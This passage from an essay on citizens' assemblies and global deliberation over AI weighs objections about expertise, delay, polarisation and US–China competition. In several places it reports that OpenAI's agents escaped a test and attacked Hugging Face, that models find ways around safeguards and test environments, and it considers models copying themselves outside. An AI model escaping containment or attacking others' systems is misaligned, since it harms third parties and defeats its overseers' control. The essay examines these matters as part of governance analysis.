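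The argument that deliberation would prevent a backlash depends on the outcome, unlike the arguments from consent and values. If an assembly made people more hostile to AI, a company that had agreed to it only to avoid a backlash would have a reason not to hold another. People who think the public is right to resist AI would not see a backlash as a problem.

### Knowledge and the electoral mandate

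The oldest objection to public deliberation is that experts should decide, because good decisions about a complicated and dangerous technology require knowledge of how it works, which most people lack and have little reason to acquire. The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a general case of this kind in *Against Democracy* (2016), arguing that badly informed voters impose their mistakes on everybody else.

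Mini-publics partly answer this objection, since they give members time, briefings and a reason to pay attention. Juries with no geneticists on them decide cases that depend on DNA evidence. The objection is still strong for technical questions, such as whether a particular safety test is reliable, because members who can't judge a briefing for themselves have to trust whoever wrote it.

Secrecy is a harder problem than ignorance, because teaching people can't make up for evidence that a company withholds. The independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) openly presents its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good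 reason, but a university professor outside the company would lack the same evidence as a citizens' assembly. Disqualifying the public for lacking this evidence would therefore mean disqualifying nearly all experts too.

Others object that decisions about AI should stay with elected governments, because voters choose legislators and can remove them but have neither power over the members of a citizens' assembly. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont develops a version of this objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), which argues that giving mini-publics such as citizens' assemblies the power to decide would require everyone else to defer blindly to people chosen by lottery.

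This argument counts strongly against letting an assembly make law, but only weakly against asking for its advice. Legislators also learn very little from elections about voters' views on AI, because so few people vote on it. Polls can't fill that gap. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that they give only broad indications of how people might judge different proposals. A legislator who wants to know what voters would think after studying the subject could learn more from an assembly than from elections or polls, and would still be free to ignore its advice.

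Frazier would go further and give people chosen by lot a real decision. His proposal concerns the "constitutions" of AI models, the documents that set out the values and rules a company trains a model to follow:

- A representative group of 100 Americans, chosen at random, would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI.
- The group would select three constitutions from a pool. AI companies, non-profits and universities could submit them, and so could any member of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures.
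- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, would test how models trained on each constitution behave and could recommend a review when AI capabilities changed.
- Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. Others could ignore them.

Frazier argues that Congress is ill-suited to this task because so many Americans distrust it and would reject whatever it chose. But that distrust doesn't give a council of 100 strangers a mandate. A better defence is that elected officials would have to create the council and could abolish it, like any other body to which they delegate decisions.

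### The cost of delay

Some argue that governments should not make companies wait for public deliberation before deploying advanced AI. Deliberation takes months, and if advanced AI will cure diseases and make people richer, each month of delay means more deaths and less wealth. The investor Marc Andreessen made the point about delay bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

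A rough calculation shows what this depends on. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, so that a year's delay costs 6 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points.

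If AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as would be lost by waiting. This calculation leaves out lost wealth and counts a death at 90 the same as a death at 9, but it shows how much the disagreement depends on each side's estimate of the risk. People who put the risk of extinction at 10% will think a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes even a tenth of that risk, while people who put it at one in a million will think the delay is a catastrophe, because even removing the whole risk would save only 8,000 lives on average.

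One weakness in the case for deliberation is that a year of discussion lowers the risk from AI only if researchers use the time to improve safety or the assembly's conclusions change what companies do. But deliberation doesn't have to cause delay, because an assembly can meet while companies keep working. Its members may also conclude that AI should be deployed sooner. Participants in Meta's forum became more positive about AI.

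### Steering and party politics

Organisers can steer a forum through the questions, speakers and briefing papers they choose, and they may have interests of their own. The views presented as the public's may therefore be the organisers'. Frazier supports public involvement but warns of "participation washing", in which an institution consults people for show.

His own council would also be vulnerable. Experts from government and industry would compile the training material, and members could select constitutions but not write them. If AI companies supplied most of the entries, the council might have to choose between three documents that suited the industry. The petition route reduces this risk, but mainly groups that can afford to collect 100,000 signatures could use it.

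If AI is used to run the discussion, the model's own values could also bias the results. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes that the companies with the most popular chatbots use them to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. The models would then draft a statement that most people could accept. She acknowledges the risk of bias, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society.

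Landemore suggests having several models debate each other so that people can check a record of the disagreements. But she accepts that a few companies would still control all the models. A simpler safeguard would be to publish the raw answers, with names removed, and let independent researchers write competing summaries.

The best general reply to the worry that organisers will steer an assembly is that every way of making decisions gives somebody control of the agenda. Lobbyists influence what legislators hear, and a company's executives decide what reaches its board. An assembly that publishes its briefings and lets rival experts question one another may be easier to scrutinise than a legislature or a company board. The comparison favours an assembly only if its organisers publish everything and have no stake in the answer.

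A different objection is that more public debate could make good AI rules less likely than quiet negotiation would. The rules need votes from both parties to survive a change of government, and American politicians and broadcasters tend to take sides on any issue that becomes prominent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has provided some of the best-known evidence for the psychology behind this, which he calls "group polarisation". In 2005 he and two colleagues gathered about 60 people in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change and two other divisive subjects in small groups. Afterwards, the liberals had generally become more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

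But those groups consisted of like-minded people, whereas a well-run mini-public brings together people with different views. The experiment is therefore better evidence about arguments on social media than about citizens' assemblies. Avoiding public deliberation may not prevent a partisan split either. The gap between liberals' and conservatives' views on extinction risk from AI widened before any national forum on the subject existed, and candidates have already campaigned on data centres. The objection does justify some care over sponsorship. If Democrats alone called for an assembly on AI, many Republicans would probably dismiss its findings without reading them.

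### How far AI moves in a year

The most practical objection is that forums are too slow. An assembly needs time to recruit members, brief them and let them deliberate. AI may change so much in the meantime that the assembly's conclusions apply to systems no longer in use.

METR's figures make it possible to estimate how much. METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, a process lasting *t* months will see time horizons multiply by 2^(*t*/3.6). For a one-year process, that is

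12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings, and 2^3.3 ≈ 10.

The best public models could do some tasks that take a person 27 hours, or three to four working days. If this trend continued, an assembly that started at that point would report when AI could do some tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. The table repeats this calculation for processes of other lengths and for a doubling time twice as long.

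| Process | Length | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing for the council that Frazier proposes | 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| France's climate convention | About 8.5 months | 5 times | 2.3 times |
| A one-year assembly | 12 months | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| One term of Frazier's council | 24 months | 100 times | 10 times |

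The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If it were 10% shorter or longer, the time horizon would grow between 8 and 13 times in a year. The time horizons themselves were much less certain.

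It's less clear what a tenfold increase in time horizon means. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that some tenfold increases are harder than others. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Time horizons therefore made early progress look more impressive than it was. This matters less for the next year because leading models passed the easier range, below 30 minutes, some time ago.

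A bigger doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolations gave time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's data did and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. If he is right, an assembly has more time than the tenfold figure suggests, but relying on that would be unwise because even the slower rate in the table triples AI's time horizon in a year.

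Rapid AI progress affects some of an assembly's decisions more than others. A recommendation about which tasks AI agents may do without supervision could be obsolete before the members vote on it. Their view of how much risk a company may impose on the public should last much longer, since it doesn't depend on what the newest model can do.

Legislation is no quicker than public deliberation. France's climate convention first met in October 2019, and the main law that followed it passed in August 2021. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would have grown about 70-fold over those 22 months. The objection that deliberation is too slow therefore applies to parliaments too, and if speed were the only consideration, company executives and emergency officials would make every decision.

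Landemore proposes deliberating in stages that move at different speeds. A consultation through chatbots could produce a rough draft within months, live online discussions between people would then correct it, and citizens' assemblies would revise it later if there was time. The public would then have given at least some input if AI advanced faster than expected, but AI companies would have the most control over the quickest stage. DemocracyNext suggests that slowness may be useful, because making room to deliberate could delay decisions just long enough to take safety into account. That would work only if somebody made AI companies wait.

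### Dividing the work between citizens and experts

One response to the problems of speed and knowledge is to give assemblies only the tasks that suit them. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, distinguishes four:

1. An assembly would set out what society values and how much risk it will accept.
2. Experts would diagnose technical incidents, which need quick work, specialised knowledge and sometimes secrecy.
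3. Officials would choose the response to an emergency, but within limits that an assembly had helped to set in advance.
4. Afterwards, an assembly would review whether the institutions involved had acted legitimately.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how an assembly might work alongside engineers and officials. Before the attack, an assembly could have recommended that any company whose agents break out of a test must stop the test, tell the victims at once and inform the public within, say, a week. When the agents escaped, engineers would have worked out how they did it, and officials could have ordered further tests to stop without waiting for the assembly to meet. Without needing to understand how the agents got in, the assembly's members could then have asked why OpenAI's first announcements implied that the attacks were less serious than outside investigators later found.

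This division answers the objection about knowledge better than any amount of briefing could, and it greatly weakens the objection about speed. But limits set in advance may not fit an incident that nobody imagined. Frazier advises lawmakers to regulate outcomes rather than details such as the number of parameters in a model. This would help, because a rule like "do not attack other people's computers" will stay relevant longer than one about a particular kind of software.

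Reviewing a company's conduct afterwards can discipline it for a data breach or a hacking incident, but it offers no protection against extinction or a permanent loss of control. Protection against those dangers depends on the limits the assembly set beforehand and on whether anybody enforces them. A review would also need access to the company's records. If METR had to publish its assessment with most of the best evidence missing, an assembly without legal powers would probably get even less evidence.

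### Is deployment the right moment?

A public decision about whether to release an AI model may come too late if the danger is loss of control, because a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had asked whether the public should use them. Landemore and Tang write that AI models have begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments. Most proposals to give the public a say still focus on deployment, because that is when a product reaches the public.

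A company's private use of a model can matter as much as its release. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If so, a company can speed up the whole field with a model the public has never seen. Counting internal use as deployment would allow a public decision about it, but not about training or testing.

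Moving the decision back to the start of training raises Collingridge's dilemma, because no single moment offers both good information and full protection. When training starts, nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do, so a regulator has to rely on rough indicators such as how much computing power the company plans to use. Testers know far more by the time of release, but the model has existed for months by then, and someone may have stolen it or it may have escaped.

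It would be impossible to hold an assembly for every model. Companies now release new ones every few months, so a year-long process for one model would still be running when several successors appeared. Standing limits make more sense. An assembly could decide that a company must stop training a model and report it if the model shows certain abilities, such as copying itself to outside computers, and could revisit that decision every year or two. Experts would test for these abilities throughout training, and the public's decision would already be in force when a result came in.

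### Two demands for public consent

The best-known demand for public consent is about developing AI rather than deploying it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". In its press release, the institute complained that technology companies were pursuing potentially dangerous technology without "guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent".

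Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex were among those who signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. In the organisers' own poll, 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo, according to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

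Because deployment would require both scientific agreement that a system is safe and public approval, the public could not permit a system that scientists considered unsafe, but it could refuse one they considered safe. The argument from values supports giving the public that power, since people might reasonably not want to live in a world where machines do nearly all mental work better than they do, even if the machines never hurt anyone. The argument from delay counts against it, because if superintelligence were safe and could cure most diseases, people who wanted the cures would die because a majority was uneasy.

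The Statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in" or specify who would measure it. A poll would be the cheapest method and probably the worst, because whoever wrote the question could largely decide the result. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban on more powerful AI fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed. A vote in Congress or a referendum would be harder to manipulate, though the United States has never held a national referendum. A citizens' assembly could test whether support survived the arguments on each side, but its members couldn't consent on behalf of everyone else. The vagueness was probably necessary to attract such a broad list of signatories, and it is common in statements of principle, but a law would have to be more precise.

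*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which followed in March, repeats the demand and extends it well beyond superintelligence. It says AI should make major changes to work and society only with democratic support, and never by "unilateral corporate or government decree". The inclusion of governments suggests that winning an election would not count as sufficient approval, but the Declaration doesn't describe what would. Highly autonomous AI would need review before development unless it was clear that people could control it, while chatbots would need testing before deployment for harms such as encouraging suicidal thoughts. This difference in timing is sensible because a faulty chatbot is much easier to withdraw than a highly autonomous system.

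More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed the principles, including trade unions, evangelical leaders and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, backed the spirit of the principles but added that workers must help decide when and how companies develop and deploy AI. The range of signatories is some evidence that public debate need not divide opinion on AI along party lines, at least while the principles remain general.

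The Declaration did not come from public deliberation. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that members of the coalition wrote it in a series of workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. The organisers polled likely voters on the principles, but those voters could not discuss or amend them. Campaigners don't need a mandate to campaign, and the lack of one doesn't make their demands wrong. But the two documents are evidence of what a wide range of prominent people want for the public, and somebody else would still have to consult the public.

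Neither document specifies which public must consent. The argument from consent applies as much to someone in Lagos or Jakarta as to an American, because superintelligence would affect people everywhere. Most of the leading companies are American, which might seem to favor counting only a majority in the United States, but people elsewhere cannot vote in American elections and would have no seat in an American assembly.

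## Proposals for a global conversation and the objection from international competition

Even if people everywhere deserve a say over superintelligence, a country that holds its companies back while the world deliberates could lose its lead to one that doesn't. President Trump often makes this objection. In September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies had backed a slower pace, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

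In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI that China controlled.

Vance's worry would go away if he could be sure that China would pause too, but Trump's would remain, because if the winner takes everything, a country should race whatever its rival does. A global conversation is much more likely to help if most leaders think like Vance.

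Competition with China is an objection to slowing AI development, so it counts against a public conversation only if a government makes companies wait for an assembly or the assembly asks for a slowdown. Even a country that pauses can keep its lead. If it is nine months ahead and stops for three, it is still six months ahead, provided its rivals don't use the time to copy its work.

### The stag hunt

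Landemore and Tang reply that both governments might prefer to slow down together. They describe one race between companies and another between countries, and argue that American companies and officials use the race between countries as their main excuse for resisting rules on the race between companies. They think such races are closer to a "stag hunt" than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people see them and in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but will settle for a hare if the others seem likely to leave.

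Suppose the payoffs to a government are as follows, where "pacing" means developing AI slowly enough to make it safe. The numbers are invented.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Own country paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **Own country races** | 3 | 3 |

If the chance that the rival paces is *p*, a government gets 4*p* on average from pacing and 3 from racing. Pacing is therefore better only when *p* is above 75%. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to pace expects 2.4 from pacing, so it races. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and get 3, although both would have preferred to pace and get 4.

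Cooperation is harder with more rivals, because one defector is enough to make it fail. A company with five competitors that decide independently would have to be about 94% sure that each will cooperate to be 75% sure that they all will. A government can solve this problem by passing a law that binds all its companies, but no authority can do the same for the United States and China.

### If racing alone pays more

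The answer changes if a country gains more by racing alone than by sharing a slowdown. Suppose racing yields 5 when the rival paces and still yields 3 when both race. The expected payoff from racing is then 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from pacing for every value of *p*. Even a government certain that its rival would pace would race, so trust alone can't help. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Trump's remark about winning implies.

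Landemore and Tang argue that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead, which might ruin everyone, including the leader. That depends on how dangerous AI is. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump has called the existential threat a "hoax". To someone who believes that, a shared slowdown just means slower growth, and its payoff might be below 3, in which case the situation is not a stag hunt. So the disagreement between Trump and the people who want to slow down is at least as much about the risk as about China.

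Inspections could turn a prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. Suppose an agreement lasts a year, inspectors expose any cheating after three months, and the other side then starts racing too. The cheat gets 5 for a quarter of the year and 3 for the rest, an average of 3.5, which is now less than the 4 from pacing together. The country that kept its word gets 0 for a quarter of the year and 3 for the rest, an average of 2.25. Pacing is better when

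4*p* + 2.25(1 − *p*) > 3.5*p* + 3(1 − *p*),

which means *p* must be above 60%. If it takes inspectors more than six months to catch a cheat, no amount of trust makes pacing the better choice.

This calculation assumes that a country can recover from a three-month disadvantage. If AI is by then rapidly improving itself, three months could be decisive, and inspectors would have to be much quicker.

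### Could a worldwide assembly supply the trust?

Landemore and Tang say that countries need verification and a witness all sides believe before they can rely on each other. Outside evaluators could provide some verification, but they wouldn't reassure a rival government as long as AI companies set their own risk limits. The witness would be a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

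In an essay the month before, Landemore explained how a worldwide assembly might work. Countries would hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and send the results to a final global assembly convened by the UN. The global assembly's members could approve, amend or replace the drafts from earlier and quicker online consultations. The result would be a kind of constitution for AI with the same standing as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it for decades. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips.

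Washington most needs to know whether China is secretly training a more powerful model, and an assembly of one hundred people chosen by lot could not find that out. In Xiyue's division of labour between citizens and experts, this would be a job for experts. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, each sent its own inspectors to the other's bases rather than relying on a neutral public.

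The assembly could be more useful in deciding what the inspectors should look for. Two governments that accept inspections must still agree on what counts as racing, and each will suspect the other of proposing a limit that suits its own companies. Both might find it easier to accept a limit proposed by a body that neither controls.

But the United States might not see the assembly as neutral. If seats were allocated by population, an assembly of 100 would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. Trump, like many other presidents, would probably not let such a body judge whether American companies were developing AI too fast.

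The penalties that Landemore suggests could matter more, because they change the payoffs. If a country lost more than 1 point for breaking ranks, it would get less than 4 from racing alone, even in the prisoner's dilemma above. American companies depend on chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands, so both places could penalize the United States. But they also depend on American military protection and would be reluctant to do so.

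An assembly might therefore persuade a government to take the last step if that government is already 70% sure of its rival. It could do little to persuade a government that suspects its rival of cheating, and nothing to persuade one that thinks the danger is made up.

### Other designs

Several groups had proposed worldwide deliberation before the events of September 2026. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for choosing citizens by lot. In 2024, the British campaign group Connected by Data published a paper with five options, which its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) summarises.

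| Option | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Citizens from around the world examine the conclusions of AI summits and scientific reports |
| Independent global assembly | A worldwide mini-public writes consensus reports, and a "cultural wave" spreads its ideas |
| Distributed dialogue | Partner organisations hold local discussions to a common plan, and a global report combines the results |
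| Collective intelligence | Large numbers of people take part through digital platforms, some by invitation and some by choice |
| Commissioning body | Experts pay existing assemblies to discuss AI, for example by asking a standing climate assembly about its environmental effects |

The independent assembly is closest to what Landemore and Tang want, and collective intelligence resembles the online consultation that Landemore would hold first. Distributed dialogue would reach far more people than one assembly and let them talk in their own languages, but whoever combines hundreds of local reports into one will have a lot of influence over what "the world" seems to think. The commissioning body would probably be the cheapest, since the assemblies already exist, but a climate assembly is unlikely to have much to say about superintelligence.

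The deliberative review looks like the most practical proposal for dealing with international competition. The UN now has a scientific panel that reports on the risks of AI, and citizens could respond to each report by saying which risks they would accept. That would give governments a limit to negotiate over without requiring them to recognise a new world body.

Connected by Data is now the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to connect community assemblies to international talks. Its report, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, argues that AI rules made without the people they affect will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. The campaign is easier to start because it doesn't depend on agreement between the United States and China, but for the same reason it doesn't answer the objection from international competition.

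Other proposals would give citizens much more power. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for a Global AI Assembly as part of a plan in which the public sets AI's rules and goals, shares in its wealth and owns governing stakes in powerful AI companies. A government that already fears losing its lead in AI would probably not agree to share ownership of its best companies with the rest of the world.

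In early 2026 a group of citizens who had studied AI risk together for five weeks recommended a Global Citizens AI Assembly, whose members would be chosen by lot and serve no more than two or three years. The assembly would "prescribe solutions" and monitor whether countries obeyed the rules, according to Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026). Randomly chosen citizens are least able to do the monitoring. The group would have preferred to pause AI development until developers could make it safe, but called this unrealistic because important projects were already using AI.

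There is good evidence that a worldwide assembly is feasible. In 2021 the Global Assembly on the climate brought together 100 people for 68 hours over 11 weeks, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report*. The organisers picked 100 points on a map, weighted by population, and local groups recruited candidates near each one. One member, Mulki Devi, a farmer in the Indian state of Bihar, said that people who suffer most from climate change should have a place in decisions about it (Global Assembly, 2022). Meta's first community forum, on bullying in virtual reality, included nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries.

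There is much less evidence that governments listen. The 2021 assembly presented its declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, where negotiators had no obligation to use it. A later global assembly of 105 people discussed food and climate. A commentator for Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, wrote that the assembly's influence on real decisions mattered less than its proof that ordinary people can handle such subjects. That is a fair defence of assemblies in general, but an assembly meant to slow an arms race would have to influence the people directing that race. Democracy Without Borders also reported that David Levai of the Iswe Foundation, which helps to organise global assemblies, said the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future "showed no political will" for them.

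### What governments have done

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the closest thing to an official global conversation. The General Assembly created it and the scientific panel in August 2025, and launched the dialogue that September. At the launch meeting, Baerbock (2025) said in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* that changes that once took decades or centuries now happened in months. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

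The Dialogue's first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened it by warning that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" without a plan or people's consent, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026). The Dialogue brings together governments and interested organisations, not citizens chosen by lot. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) lists the aims of the Dialogue and the panel as sharing expertise, promoting common standards and giving developing countries a stronger voice. The Dialogue can't make binding rules, and it isn't the kind of global conversation in which ordinary people could decide how fast AI should develop.

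AI dominated the opening of the General Assembly that September. On Monday 21 September the scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries, most of them European and led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Roytburg reports that they also called for binding safety measures, which neither the United States nor China supported. Aguirre (2026) gives an account of the week in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

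The next day Guterres called for "responsible pacing". He compared AI to nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when rivals accepted that they had to manage a shared threat to their existence, and proposed an international system for managing AI risks under independent oversight. President Emmanuel Macron of France said countries that didn't want to be vassals of the great powers should pool their money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, according to the South Korean report *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026). This would make France and its partners less dependent on American and Chinese companies, but it would also add another competitor to the AI race. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned against developing technology without rules or ethical limits.

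Trump told the same meeting that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle "something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", and that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about global warming (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). But he said "we have to be careful". According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he planned to have the Department of Justice watch AI closely.

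His position was not new. When the Security Council debated AI a year earlier, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised control by international bodies. Other speakers called the technology a "double-edged sword" (United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*). On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the head of Hugging Face, who asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better reporting of incidents.

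The same week, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The two had discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Some analysts thought the channel might matter more in the long run than anything else at the summit, including an extension of the tariff truce (The News International, *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?*, 2026).

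A channel for talks is not a promise to slow down, but it suggests that Trump objects more to a world body than to any contact with China. That somewhat supports Landemore and Tang's view that the race isn't a pure prisoner's dilemma. The two governments could start by warning each other when AI agents escape from a test. Each honest warning would make the next one a little easier to believe, though a government that has to be 75% sure of its rival would need many of them.

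Other countries can also act without waiting for the United States or China. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to shut AI companies out of its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. If the 22 countries did this together, racing would become less profitable for the companies. But those countries would also lose access to some of the best AI, and Trump might well retaliate with tariffs.

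### People who cannot speak freely

A worldwide assembly would include many people who risk punishment for criticising their government. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates countries' political systems, estimated that 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. That figure overstates the problem because it includes India, where people still argue about politics in public and vote governments out. But it also includes China, which would have 17 of the 100 seats and whose people's views matter a great deal for any slowdown.

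Chinese members of a global assembly might repeat their government's position out of caution, and Chinese officials might decide who could take part. Leaving China out would exclude a sixth of humanity and give Beijing an easy reason to reject the assembly's conclusions. Chinese people living abroad could speak more freely, but they are not typical of people living in China.

Secret ballots and false names would offer some protection, especially if the organisers published only worldwide totals. Landemore wants the online consultation to show where regions disagree, for example over privacy and economic development. This would be useful, but publishing a separate result for China would expose Chinese participants to pressure to give the approved answer. A separate result from an assembly would also be imprecise, since a random sample of 17 people has a margin of error of about 24 percentage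 points.

Even if the Chinese members spoke freely, their views would not show what their government would do, so public pressure would affect the two governments unequally. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and American politicians had to take notice. That same month a few people in Moscow founded the Group to Establish Trust between the USSR and the USA, and within weeks the Soviet authorities had confined one founder to a psychiatric hospital. If an assembly asked both sides to slow AI down, an American president would have to answer to voters who agreed with the assembly, while Xi Jinping would not. American officials might reasonably fear that the pressure would slow only their own side.

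That is a reason to insist on inspections, but not a good reason to leave people in autocracies out of the conversation. In the UN's Dialogue, Chinese diplomats speak for 1.4 billion people who had no free vote on who represents them. Seventeen citizens voting by secret ballot would be a poor sample of China, but they could at least disagree with the diplomats.
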